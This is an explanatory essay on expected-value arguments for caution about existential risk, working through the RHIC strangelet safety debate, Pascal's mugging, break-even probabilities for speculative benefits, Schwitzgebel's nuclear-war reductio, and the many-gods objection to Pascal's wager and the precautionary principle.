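# Expected-value arguments about existential risk, and whether speculative benefits cancel them

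## What is the expected-value argument for caution?

The expected-value argument for caution is the argument, made in decision theory and ethics, that even a tiny chance of human extinction can be reason enough to forgo or delay an act, because the loss would be so great. Physicists and philosophers have debated it in connection with nuclear weapons, particle colliders, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence. Critics reply that the same act may also have a tiny, unmeasured chance of doing equally enormous good, which may cancel or outweigh the risk.

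The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a house worth £300,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down this year, and a £30 smoke alarm would halve that chance. Without the alarm, the expected loss is £300 (0.001 × £300,000). With it, the expected loss is £150, or £180 including the price of the alarm. Buying the alarm is therefore better by £120, even though the house would almost certainly not have burned down without it.

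The probabilities in such sums are often credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. For example, someone who thinks a coin is as likely to land heads as tails has a credence of 0.5 in heads. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from the frequency of past fires, but there are no past human extinctions to count, so estimates of extinction risk have to rely heavily on credences.

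An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it similarly in *Existential Risks* (2002). A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover.

With these terms the argument goes like this:

1. The act has some probability *p*, greater than zero, of causing human extinction.
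2. Extinction would be a loss of enormous size, *L*.
3. The act's expected loss is therefore at least *p* × *L*, which can be large even when *p* is small.
4. Caution (not acting, waiting, or finding a safer way) costs less than *p* × *L*.
5. One should choose the option with the higher expected value.
6. So one should choose caution.

Premise 1 is weaker than it looks, because a probability above zero can still be too small to matter. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the odds of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even with all eight billion people now alive at stake, the expected number of deaths is practically zero. Premise 4 covers more than it seems to, because the cost of caution includes whatever good the act would have done.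 Studying the dangers alone therefore can't settle whether that premise is true.

### The Brookhaven collider

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together to recreate the state of the universe just after the Big Bang. Some people feared that a collision might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical speck of "strange" matter. In the worst case, as *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes it, the strangelet would convert all the normal matter it touched into strange matter until, after many years, it had converted the whole planet. The official safety review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, concluded that well-established physical laws firmly excluded this and the other catastrophes it considered.

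Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked for a limit on the risk that would hold even if the theory of strange matter was wrong. Cosmic rays include heavy nuclei, which occasionally collide nearly head-on in space, much as gold nuclei do in the collider. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, some would end up in the gas that forms new stars and would eventually consume those stars in explosions resembling supernovae. A typical galaxy has fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years, and Dar and colleagues reasoned that astronomers would have noticed if strangelets were increasing that number by half. From this they derived a chance of less than 10⁻¹⁹ that any one collision makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. At 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year for ten years, the risk of catastrophe is below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in fifty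 million, which they considered a safe and stringent bound.

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent did not. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the bound by the number of people then alive, about 6 billion:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120

A risk equal to the published limit would mean 120 expected deaths over ten years. The most conservative bound in the official review, about one in 100,000, would allow up to 60,000.

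Alvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists behind the supernova bound, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent's defence of the multiplication rests on two principles. The first is that people are normally averse to risk, which is why they buy insurance that loses them money on average, so a possible loss is at least as bad as a certain loss equal to its expected value. The second is that the death of *N* people is at least *N* times as bad as the death of one. Together they imply that a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing everybody is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. Kent thought it clear that no government would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill that many. Rejecting the conclusion requires welcoming risk or holding that each death matters less as the number of deaths grows, and neither seems an attractive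 basis for public policy.

The figure of 120 is based on an upper bound rather than an estimate, because the supernova record shows only that the risk is no higher than a certain level. The record would look the same if the risk were zero, and Kent says it is precisely zero if current theory is correct. He objected to people offering the bound as sufficient reassurance by itself. He proposed testing such a bound by asking whether one would go ahead if the true risk were exactly at the limit. If not, the case for safety needs something more, such as the theoretical arguments, whose strength he deliberately left aside. His calculation therefore does not show that RHIC was dangerous, but it does show that a bound of one in fifty million still allows for a substantial expected loss when the whole population is at stake. He also thought that more theoretical work, perhaps combined with some tentative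 preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have lowered the bounds a good deal, though he accepted that stricter limits on risk might delay or rule out some interesting experiments.

### Counting future generations

The 120 expected deaths include only people alive at the time. Extinction would also prevent all later lives, which Kent roughly counted. He supposed that humanity has a reasonable chance of lasting as long as the Earth does, about a billion more years, with a population of ten billion, a lifespan of a hundred years and a quality of life no worse than today's. He left out settlement of other planets. These assumptions give 10¹⁰ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life, or 10¹⁷ lives. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) cites an estimate that about 100 billion people have lived so far, so Kent's figure is about a million times larger. If these future lives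 count fully, a risk at the supernova bound amounts to an expected loss of two billion lives.

Kent conceded that this step is controversial, starting with the question of who is harmed if the people concerned never exist. Even if future lives count fully, the arithmetic wrongly assumes that humanity, once it has escaped this one catastrophe, will be safe for the next billion years, when extinction risks recur every century. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) raises this objection to a similar figure of Bostrom's, 10¹⁶ lives, which assumes one billion people for a billion years. To have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving those ten million centuries, humanity would need a risk of only about one in a million per century. Yet many of the writers who stress the value of the far future put the risk for this century alone at 15 to 20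 per cent.

If existential risk stays at 20 per cent per century, the expected future is four more centuries, or about 40 billion lives at Kent's population of ten billion. A risk at the supernova bound then means an expected loss of some 800 future lives instead of two billion. With a constant risk of 1 per cent, the expected future holds about a trillion lives. The larger totals return if existential risk soon falls from its present high level to a very low one and stays there, as some defenders of the argument believe it will. Extinction would be a vast loss on any of these assumptions, but the size of the loss depends on guesses about the remote future that can change it by a factor of a million or more.

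### Pascal's mugging

If only the product *p* × *L* matters, someone who can make *L* as large as he likes seems able to demand anything. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described this problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, whose name alludes to Blaise Pascal's wager that one should believe in God for the sake of an infinite reward. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The carets stand for repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of threes 7.6 trillion levels high, and 3^^^^3 is far bigger again. The threat is almost certainly a lie. But a few more symbols increase the number of victims enormously while making the threat hardly any more complicated, so a reasoner who assigns probabilities by simplicity has no grounds for lowering the probability as fast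 as the number of victims grows. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay, but admitted that he had no satisfactory account of where the reasoning fails.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the problem into a dialogue with smaller numbers. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds ten livres, worth one happy day to him. In exchange, the mugger promises to return tomorrow and use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger both can and will do this at one in 10 quadrillion, so the expected return is 100 happy days in exchange for one. Because he maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on how good an outcome can be, Pascal hands over the wallet. Every quantity in the story is finite, so the result does not depend on the paradoxes of infinity that trouble Pascal's original wager.

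Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* removes the magic that makes both stories easy to dismiss. In a pub, a mugger asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity, and that the brewery also runs a vaccine laboratory, which is £2 short on its electricity bill. Pascal gives the plague a credence of one in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, so one in a quadrillion for the whole. The mugger has brought academic papers on the long-term future, and Pascal accepts from them that ten quadrillion people may yet live, which is Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶. Buying the pint would therefore save ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity is 99 per cent likely to die out some other way before its billion years are up. The mugger divides by a hundred, which still leaves a tenth of a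 life in expectation.

He then points out that the argument works without a stranger. Driving to one shop instead of another slightly raises the chance of a collision with a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal invents an equally silly story about the other shop and suggests that the two balance out. The mugger replies that having a story for each shop doesn't make the stories equally probable, and that with stakes this high, even the smallest difference in probability determines which shop to choose.

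These stories count against the argument for caution only where the probability is tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) raises the mugging as an objection to its own case for taking AI risk seriously and replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are very far from tiny. The reply seems right for AI, but it doesn't apply to the collider, where nobody claimed a large probability. One could also adopt a rule of ignoring probabilities below some threshold, though such rules have their own problems.

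### Small probabilities and unknown ones

Both muggers succeed by making the victim name a probability. Bostrom's Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. If he had said one in 10 quintillion, the expected value of the same offer would have been a tenth of a happy day, and he would have kept his wallet. Nothing he has observed favours one estimate over the other.

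A small probability, as the term is used here, is one for which evidence or a well-tested model gives a low value. The chance that an asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth in a given year is about one in a hundred million, a figure Kent takes from astronomers. A probability is unknown when the evidence doesn't determine a value. Everyone may agree that it is low and still have no idea whether it is one in a million or one in 10³⁰. The strangelet risk is a mixture of the two, because the supernova argument sets an upper limit on it but doesn't determine where it lies between zero and that limit.

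A guessed probability can look the same on paper as a measured one. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the physicists behind the atomic bomb, about the wartime worry that a test might ignite the atmosphere. Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent went back to the wartime analysis and found good physical arguments against ignition, but no probability and nothing from which to derive one. Hans Bethe, who had been at Los Alamos, suggested to Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up.

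Even an honest calculation can hide an unknown. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a safety report gives the probability of catastrophe on the condition that its own argument is sound. Write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the soundness of the argument. The probability one actually wants is then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

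Suppose a report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is seriously flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe given such a flaw, the total probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Serious flaws are plausible. The supernova argument has around thirty steps, and RHIC had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety case: the Earth's survival so far is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction.

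Ord and colleagues use retraction rates as evidence of how often scientific arguments fail. These rates suggest serious flaws in at least one paper in a thousand. But they grant that we have very little idea how likely a catastrophe from the Large Hadron Collider would be if the argument for its safety failed. Their correction strengthens the case for caution by raising the probability of catastrophe, but it also makes the case less secure, because that probability now depends mostly on a term that nobody can estimate.

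The benefits of an experiment can also have unknown probabilities. Kent acknowledged that RHIC had some chance, "not necessarily small compared to" 10⁻¹⁵, of contributing to a discovery that saves or enables a great many future lives. He added that one can equally imagine unforeseen harms other than strangelets. Supernova counts can't limit the probability of these benefits or harms.

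## How can one added benefit make any risk look acceptable?

Adding one speculative benefit to the calculation can offset the collider's 120 expected deaths. Suppose there is a 2 in 100 million chance that a discovery at RHIC will one day save 6 billion people, perhaps by showing how to stop some other catastrophe. The expected number of lives saved is 2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120, the same as the expected loss at the supernova bound. The probability of this benefit is a guess, but a defender of the experiment can reply that the 2 × 10⁻⁸ used for the strangelet risk was not an estimate either, only an upper limit.

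### The break-even probability

The same thing can happen with any risky act. Let the act have an ordinary benefit *B*, which is more or less certain and already allows for ordinary costs. Let it also have a probability *p* of causing a catastrophic loss *D*, and a probability *q* of producing a vast gain *U*. When nobody has measured *q*, the gain is a speculative upside. Compared with not acting, the act changes expected value by

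*B* + *qU* − *pD*

The break-even probability, *q*\*, is the value of *q* that brings this total to zero:

*q*\* = (*pD* − *B*)/*U*

Acting has a higher expected value than caution exactly when *q* is higher than *q*\*. Because *U* is the denominator of *q*\*, a gain a thousand times larger needs only a thousandth of the probability. The gains people can imagine have no obvious limit, so they can bring *q*\* as close to zero as they like. This holds however large the risk is, because *p* can never exceed 1.

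For the collider, with *p* at the supernova bound, *D* at 6 billion lives and *B* left out, the figures are:

| Imagined gain *U* | Break-even probability *q*\* |
|---|---|
| 6 billion lives | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 trillion lives | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10¹⁷ lives | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The last row uses Kent's rough count of future lives, and its break-even probability is about the size that he was unwilling to rule out for a hugely beneficial discovery. But the last two rows are unfair to the case for caution, because they include future people in the gains but not the losses. If the loss from extinction is also 10¹⁷ lives, *pD* rises to 2 billion and *q*\* returns to 2 × 10⁻⁸. With *B* left out, *q*\*/*p* = *D*/*U*, so a probability smaller than *p* is enough only if the gain is larger than everything extinction would destroy. Someone determined to defend the experiment can still claim that new physics might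 let humanity settle the galaxy and have a thousand times as many descendants, which would lower the break-even probability to 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

An ordinary benefit can have the same effect if enough people share it. The blog post *Extinction Risks and Particle Physics*, written shortly before the Large Hadron Collider was due to start, credits the original version of this argument to the philosopher Toby Ord. Suppose that switching on the machine has a probability *P* of killing everyone and otherwise makes every life *X* times better. With *N* people, the expected value is (1 − *P*)*NX* if the machine runs and *N* if it doesn't, so running it is better when

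*X* > 1/(1 − *P*)

To offset a one-in-a-billion risk, *X*, the factor by which life improves, need only be slightly more than 1.000000001. The post suggests that the spin-offs of particle physics, including the World Wide Web, have probably improved life for much of humanity by more than that. *N*, the number of people, cancels out of the calculation, so counting future people seems to make no difference.

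Readers of the post pointed out that *N* drops out only if future people share the benefit. One compared the benefits to ripples in a pond, which weaken with distance. If extinction would cost 10¹⁷ lives, a one-in-a-billion risk is an expected loss of 100 million lives. If only the 6 billion people now alive benefit, each of their lives must improve by about 1.7 per cent to offset that loss, which is about 17 million times the original requirement. Other readers said that the real alternative was to run the machine later, after more work on its safety. If the benefit would still be available then, it is not a reason to start now.

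### Estimated and imagined benefits

Break-even figures are a normal tool of cost-benefit analysis. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) estimates what science contributes to income and health, then calculates how much biological danger would wipe out those gains. The break-even level is 0.16 per cent, equivalent to a catastrophe that kills half of humanity every 320 years. Estimates from superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, imply a level about 77 times lower, while specialists' forecasts imply about a quarter of the break-even level. Even the most pessimistic of these forecasts reduces the returns to science by only about 28 per cent.

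These forecasts may be wrong, but the break-even figure can be compared with them. A reader who distrusts them can ask whether the true danger might be four times what the specialists expect. No similar forecast exists for the chance that a discovery at RHIC saves 6 billion people, and it is hard to see what one could be based on.

The American judge Richard Posner attempted a full cost-benefit analysis of RHIC. He valued human extinction at $600 trillion, calculated a net loss of $100 million, and suggested that the experiment might not be worth running. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the collider dispute, points out that Posner took his figure for the yearly gains from research "out of the air". The same kind of calculation with different inputs gives a net gain of $1.1 billion.

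The sign changed here without any speculative benefit, and adding one makes it even easier to change. Posner's loss of $100 million is one six-millionth of the value he put on human survival, so a one-in-six-million chance of a discovery that saves humanity would have offset it. Nothing in the record of particle physics shows whether the actual chance is higher or lower.

### Cancellation, reversal and an unknown sign

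An added upside can affect the total in three ways, and people who say it "cancels" the risk do not always make clear which they mean.

If *qU* exactly equals *pD*, only *B* remains, so for someone who goes by expected value, any positive *B*, however small, justifies the risk. They should run the collider if it gives a few physicists an enjoyable afternoon at no cost, but not if it gives no pleasure and uses a pound's worth of electricity. The cancellation must be exact, however. With 10¹⁷ future lives at stake, *qU* and *pD* are 2 billion lives each. If *q* is smaller than *p* by one part in a billion, the expected loss exceeds the expected gain by two lives, which an afternoon's enjoyment does not outweigh.

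Kent's appeal to risk aversion does not always work when the benefit exactly cancels the risk. Suppose the discovery would save 6 billion people from a catastrophe that would otherwise kill everyone. The experiment then raises the chance of extinction by 2 × 10⁻⁸, and the possible discovery lowers it by the same amount. The overall chance is unchanged, so a risk-averse person has no reason to object. If the discovery would instead make life more comfortable for 6 billion people who would survive anyway, risk aversion would count against the gamble.

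With reversal, *qU* is greater than *pD* − *B*, so the act has positive expected value. If the chance of the life-saving discovery is 3 × 10⁻⁸, running the collider saves an expected 60 lives on balance, and closing it is as bad, in expectation, as letting 60 people die. Reversal is a stronger result than permission because it makes caution the wrong choice. To establish it, one has to show that *q* is at least a certain size. Saying that the discovery "might happen" shows only that *q* is greater than zero, and it could still be as small as 10⁻³⁰.

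Kent's test for safety bounds assumes that the risk is as high as the evidence allows. The matching assumption for a benefit is that its probability is as low as the evidence allows. Under these assumptions, the strangelet risk is 2 × 10⁻⁸ and the probability of the life-saving discovery is practically zero, so the expected total is again a loss of 120 lives.

With an unknown sign, *q* may lie on either side of *q*\* and nobody can tell which, so expected value gives no answer. This doesn't make the risk acceptable. Treating the unknown total as zero would be a mistake, because any small added benefit would then be enough to justify a large risk. But the argument for caution is also weaker, because caution now means giving up a potential benefit of unknown size.

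It can be clear whether a technology's benefits exceed its costs even when the range of possible outcomes is wide. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, describes a technology that costs $500 million and has benefits of somewhere between $600 million and $500 billion. A ban would be a mistake at any figure in that range, even though nobody can say which is most likely. But if costs and benefits could both be anything from zero to $900 billion or far more, with human extinction among the possible costs, Sunstein concludes that break-even analysis can't solve the problem. Adding a speculative upside to the collider moves it from something like the first case to something like the second.

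### Averaging over unknown probabilities

One way to get an answer anyway is to spread one's belief over the possible values of *p* and *q* and take the averages. Suppose all one is prepared to say is that each lies between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻³. A natural choice is to spread belief evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that every factor of ten gets the same weight. A value between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹¹ is then as likely as one between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. The average of such a distribution with lower limit *a* and upper limit *b* is

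(*b* − *a*)/ln(*b*/*a*)

which comes to about 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ for both *p* and *q*. With 6 billion lives at stake on each side, the expected loss and the expected gain are both about 290,000 lives, and they cancel.

Now suppose someone raises the upper limit for *q* to 10⁻² and changes nothing else. The average of *q* rises to about 4.3 × 10⁻⁴, nine times its previous value. The expected gain becomes 2.6 million lives, and the act has a net expected benefit of 2.3 million. Someone who favors caution could instead raise the upper limit for *p* and get a net loss of the same size.

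The averages are so sensitive because they depend almost entirely on the largest values. The top factor of ten, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, has only a ninth of the probability but contributes 90 per cent of the average. The lower limit hardly matters. Moving it from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻³⁰ still leaves the average at a third of its original value.

Changing the limit also has little effect on which outcome the person thinks is more likely. If *p* and *q* are independent, the chance that *q* is larger rises from 50 to 55 per cent. This small shift of opinion turns an exact tie into an expected gain of 2.3 million lives, and no observation of colliders, stars or past discoveries shows which upper limit is right. The tie depended on giving *p* and *q* the same range, which also needs to be justified.

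### A case for nuclear war

In *Against Longtermism* (2022), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel uses an added benefit to make nuclear war look sensible. He is arguing against the view that the effects of our actions over millions of years should weigh heavily in what we do now. Ord, who holds a view of this kind, argues that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which it may be safe for a very long time. He also thinks a nuclear war would be unlikely to wipe out humanity. Schwitzgebel replies that, if so, the best thing for humanity's long-term survival might be to come close to destroying itself now, because a nuclear war might delay the invention of even more dangerous weapons and teach the survivors to take extinction seriously.

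He later put numbers to the idea. Suppose the risk of extinction is 2 per cent per century. The chance that humanity survives the next 10,000 years, or 100 centuries, is then

0.98¹⁰⁰ = 13.3%

Suppose a nuclear war now has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction, but that if humanity survives it, greater caution lowers the risk to 1.9 per cent per century for the next 10,000 years. The chance of survival becomes

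0.95 × 0.981¹⁰⁰ = 14.0%

The war improves humanity's chances by about 0.7 percentage points. This calculation leaves out the enormous number of people the war would kill. A longtermist can include them, but if the future is large enough, their deaths will not change the answer.

For roughly the first 5,000 years, humanity is less likely to have survived if it fought the war than if it didn't, because the small reduction in risk has not yet made up for the war's initial 5 per cent chance of causing extinction. Modest changes to the assumptions also reverse the result. If the survivors' caution lowers the risk only to 1.96 per cent per century, rather than 1.9 per cent, the chance of survival with a war is 13.1 per cent, slightly worse than without one. Nobody can predict the risk of extinction over the next hundred centuries to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. If the risk does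 fall to 1.9 per cent but the war has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, the chance of survival is 13.2 per cent, which is also worse than without a war.

Schwitzgebel argues that such stories are easy to invent and put numbers on, and that we have no good way of telling which are right. He concludes that effects a million or a billion years away should not influence our decisions at all. A nuclear war would still be terrible for us, our children and our grandchildren, which he considers reason enough to avoid it. He also still wants to give priority to preventing extinction, and thinks that even a one-in-a-billion risk is worth taking seriously.

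His conclusion therefore doesn't help justify a dangerous experiment. Even if we leave out effects in the distant future, the risk to the 6 billion people alive today remains, and so do Kent's 120 expected deaths. To offset those deaths, the speculative discovery would have to save people within the next few generations.

Schwitzgebel does not claim that good and bad long-term effects are about equally likely. That claim would not be enough for his argument, because with trillions of lives at stake, even a split of 50.1 to 49.9 would determine which choice has the higher expected value. He told one reader that a longtermist who saw a 51 per cent chance that nuclear war would be better in the long run might have to advocate it.

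The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied the next day, in *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022), that the benefits of the war are far-fetched. Two years of Covid had not persuaded governments to invest seriously in preventing the next pandemic, so it is hard to believe that a rebuilt civilisation would learn much from a war centuries in its past. The war might also permanently destroy knowledge and abilities. Treating such a benefit as equal to the obvious harm, he argued, is like refusing to rescue a drowning child because he might grow up to be the next Hitler. He also objected that a war being "terrible for us", the people now alive, would not be a sufficient reason to reject it if it really were the only way to save humanity.

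Both of Chappell's points seem right. A remote benefit can matter in principle, but imagining it does not make it as likely as a harm well supported by evidence. Chappell doesn't give a number for *q*, but his reply makes a low value more reasonable. A low value is enough to defeat the case for nuclear war if the imagined benefit is modest, but not if supporters of that case are free to make the benefit larger.

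Schwitzgebel's most extreme example assumes that humanity is certain to destroy itself within 10,000 years and will badly damage the planet when it does. It values a year of Earth with humans and other species at *X*, a year with the other species alone at *X*/100, and a year on the damaged planet at *X*/200. The next billion years are then worth about 5 million *X* if humans carry on, and 10 million *X* if they die out peacefully now by having no more children. Voluntary extinction comes out twice as good because the added benefit of a billion years of healthier animals outweighs the loss of humanity, even though humans are assumed to account for 99 per cent of the planet's value while they are on it.

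### Adding another harm

Critics of an experiment can imagine things too. Suppose a critic of the collider accepts that its physics might save 6 billion people and replies that the same physics might lead to a weapon that kills 6 billion. A supporter answers that it might also lead to a defence against some further threat. With probabilities that are no more than guesses, the argument could go like this:

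| Possibility added | Probability | Change in expected lives | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strangelet destroys the Earth | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | −120 | −120 |
| A discovery saves 6 billion people | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | +120 | 0 |
| A weapon kills 6 billion people | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | −180 | −180 |
| A defence saves 6 billion people | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | +240 | +60 |

The answer depends on who adds the last row, and the formula has no rule for when to stop. The experiment breaks even if the supporter stops at the second row, but it should be cancelled if the critic adds a third. Either side can also add possible consequences of cancelling. For example, physicists who lose their collider might instead cure a disease or build a more dangerous machine.

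In a similar exchange with Schwitzgebel, Chappell listed economic growth and basic research among the things that tend to make the long-term future better. Schwitzgebel replied that both also give people more power to destroy themselves, which is plausibly why the twenty-first century is more dangerous than the seventeenth. Chappell agreed that particular technologies can bring new dangers, but maintained that greater abilities are good by default and that anyone who thinks otherwise in a given case has to explain why.

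Some added benefits can be largely discounted for specific reasons. Schwitzgebel mentioned the suggestion that global warming might be good because it could prevent an ice age tens of thousands of years from now. Chappell answered that if our descendants are still around by then, and technology has continued to develop, they will be far better able to control the climate than we are. That is a reason to give this benefit very little weight, and it doesn't depend on how many other benefits and harms one can think of. We have much less basis for judging a benefit such as an unspecified discovery in physics.

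### Whether this justifies the risk

If a speculative benefit justified running the collider at the level of risk given by the supernova bound, it would justify running it at almost any level of risk. Suppose physicists had found a 10 per cent chance that RHIC would destroy the Earth. The expected loss would be 600 million of the people then alive. A supporter who imagined a gain of 6 × 10¹⁷ lives would need only a one-in-a-billion chance of it to offset that loss. If critics also counted future lives among the losses, the supporter could imagine a larger gain. Nobody would accept this as a reason to switch on the machine. The same reasoning could also forbid harmless acts, since a critic can imagine an equally vast harm from opening a library. Because people can reach any answer they want this way, the method gives no evidence that an answer is right.

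But leaving out large benefits altogether would be a mistake. In *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios*, the legal scholar Rowell argues that governments pay close attention to possible catastrophes and largely neglect their opposites, which Rowell calls "wonders". For example, genetically modified mosquitoes might eradicate malaria, or they might ruin the ecosystems in which mosquitoes are food. Counting only the harm biases policy against new technology. Rowell finds it tempting but unreliable to ignore both extremes on the assumption that they cancel. Doing so disregards their likelihood and size, so it can mislead whenever there is evidence about either, though Rowell thinks it might be defensible where there is none.

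Kent accepted part of the objection. If scientific progress has been good for humanity on balance and is likely to remain so, he wrote, the small chance of a discovery that saves many lives can be weighed against the small chance of catastrophe. He added that this could show only that the risk was worth taking, never that it was negligible, and nobody at Brookhaven had argued that it was worth taking. His view that no government would have accepted 120 certain deaths is less persuasive against a speculative benefit, because people who share it are probably thinking of what physicists expect to learn, not of a tiny chance of saving all of humanity.

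A better defence of RHIC is to show that *p* is extremely low. If *p* is low enough that *pD* is smaller than the ordinary benefit *B*, the experiment is worth running without any speculative upside. The theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets, if sound, show that *p* is that low. If the probability of disaster were 10⁻²⁰, for example, the expected loss among 6 billion people would be less than one ten-billionth of a life, and the ordinary value of learning some physics would easily exceed it. With 10¹⁷ future lives included, the expected loss would still be only a thousandth of a life.

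## Why was the same objection made to Pascal and to the precautionary principle?

People were answering one remote possibility with another long before particle colliders existed. In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal argued that people who can't tell whether God exists should try to believe, because they have everything to gain and little to lose. Critics replied that there might also be a god who rewards disbelief. In the early 2000s philosophers made much the same reply to the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should guard against serious harm before science has established that it will happen.

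### Pascal's wager

The wager has four possible outcomes:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Believe | Infinite reward | Small cost |
| Do not believe | No reward | No cost |

The small cost might be a lifetime of early Sunday mornings. If *p* is the probability that God exists and *c* is the cost of believing for nothing, the expected value of believing is

*p* × ∞ − (1 − *p*)*c* = ∞

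and the expected value of not believing is zero. The size of *p* makes no difference as long as it is above zero. Someone who gives God one chance in a trillion gets the same answer as someone who gives him one in two. Some versions add eternal punishment for unbelievers, which makes disbelief look even worse.

The many-gods objection, which The Philosophers' Magazine traces back to Denis Diderot, adds another column:

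| | A god rewards belief | A god rewards disbelief | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe | Infinite reward | No reward | Small cost |
| Do not believe | No reward | Infinite reward | No cost |

In *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, Turner and Hartzell (2004) imagine a god who rewards people for following the evidence and severely punishes those who believe in order to avoid future harm. This god would punish the people who took Pascal's advice. If the reward is infinite, disbelief has infinite expected value too, however unlikely this god is. If the punishment is infinite, believing has an infinite expected gain from Pascal's god and an infinite expected loss from this one, and ∞ − ∞ has no definite value.

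Pascal's wager has a problem even if only one god is considered. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, quotes an example from the philosopher Alan Hájek in which someone ignores Pascal and goes out for a hamburger. There is some chance that this person will end up believing in God anyway, and that chance, multiplied by an infinite reward, gives going out for the hamburger infinite expected value too.

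The usual reply is that some gods are better supported than others. A long religious tradition may offer some evidence for its god, while there is none for a god that a philosopher made up. Suppose the god who rewards belief has a probability of one in a thousand, the god who rewards disbelief has a probability of one in a million, and each offers a billion happy days. The expected value of belief is a million happy days, and that of disbelief is only a thousand. But if both rewards are infinite, both expected values are infinite too, and belief no longer has the higher one.

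The reply therefore needs an extra rule, such as choosing the option most likely to win the reward when several options have infinite expected value. The rule is sensible, but it isn't part of the original calculation, and it makes the wager depend on evidence about which god is more likely. Pascal was addressing people who thought the evidence could not settle such questions. The philosopher Craig Duncan thinks the ambitious form of the many-gods objection fails, but that a modest one still defeats the wager, because someone who cannot tell whether there is a god is also poorly placed to say what a god would reward.

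### Manson's catastrophe principle

The precautionary principle entered international law in 1987, when North Sea countries adopted a version of it to control pollution. The best-known wording comes from the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992. Under it, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment.

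Turner and Hartzell report that Neil Manson, in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), found the same three parts in every version of the principle. A damage condition describes the harm an activity might cause. A knowledge condition specifies how well established the link between the activity and the harm has to be. The remedy is what people should do if both conditions hold, from paying for more research to banning the activity. In the Rio version, the damage must be serious or irreversible, the knowledge can fall short of full certainty, and the remedy is a cost-effective measure.

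Manson then considered a version he called the catastrophe principle. Here the damage is catastrophic, and the knowledge condition is satisfied if the catastrophe is merely possible, meaning that nothing we know rules it out. His example, which Rendall retells, is climate change:

1. Continued greenhouse gas emissions might cause a catastrophe, so we must cut them.
2. Cutting emissions might cause a worldwide depression, which might bring militarist governments to power, which might lead to a global nuclear war. So we must not cut them.

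The catastrophe principle applies whenever a catastrophe is possible. Dangerous warming and the nuclear war are both possible, so the principle both requires and forbids the cuts. This holds even if the war is much less likely than the warming, because the principle doesn't compare likelihoods.

Pascal's wager and the catastrophe principle have the same weakness because both are meant to work without anyone knowing how large a probability is. In the wager, the infinite reward makes every positive probability equally good. Under the catastrophe principle, a possibility either counts or doesn't, with no weighting by probability. Both arguments are therefore easy to apply when evidence is scarce, but counterexamples are just as easy to find, since the rival possibility needn't be probable either. One can reply similarly to Pascal's mugging by imagining other muggers who would punish the victim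 for paying.

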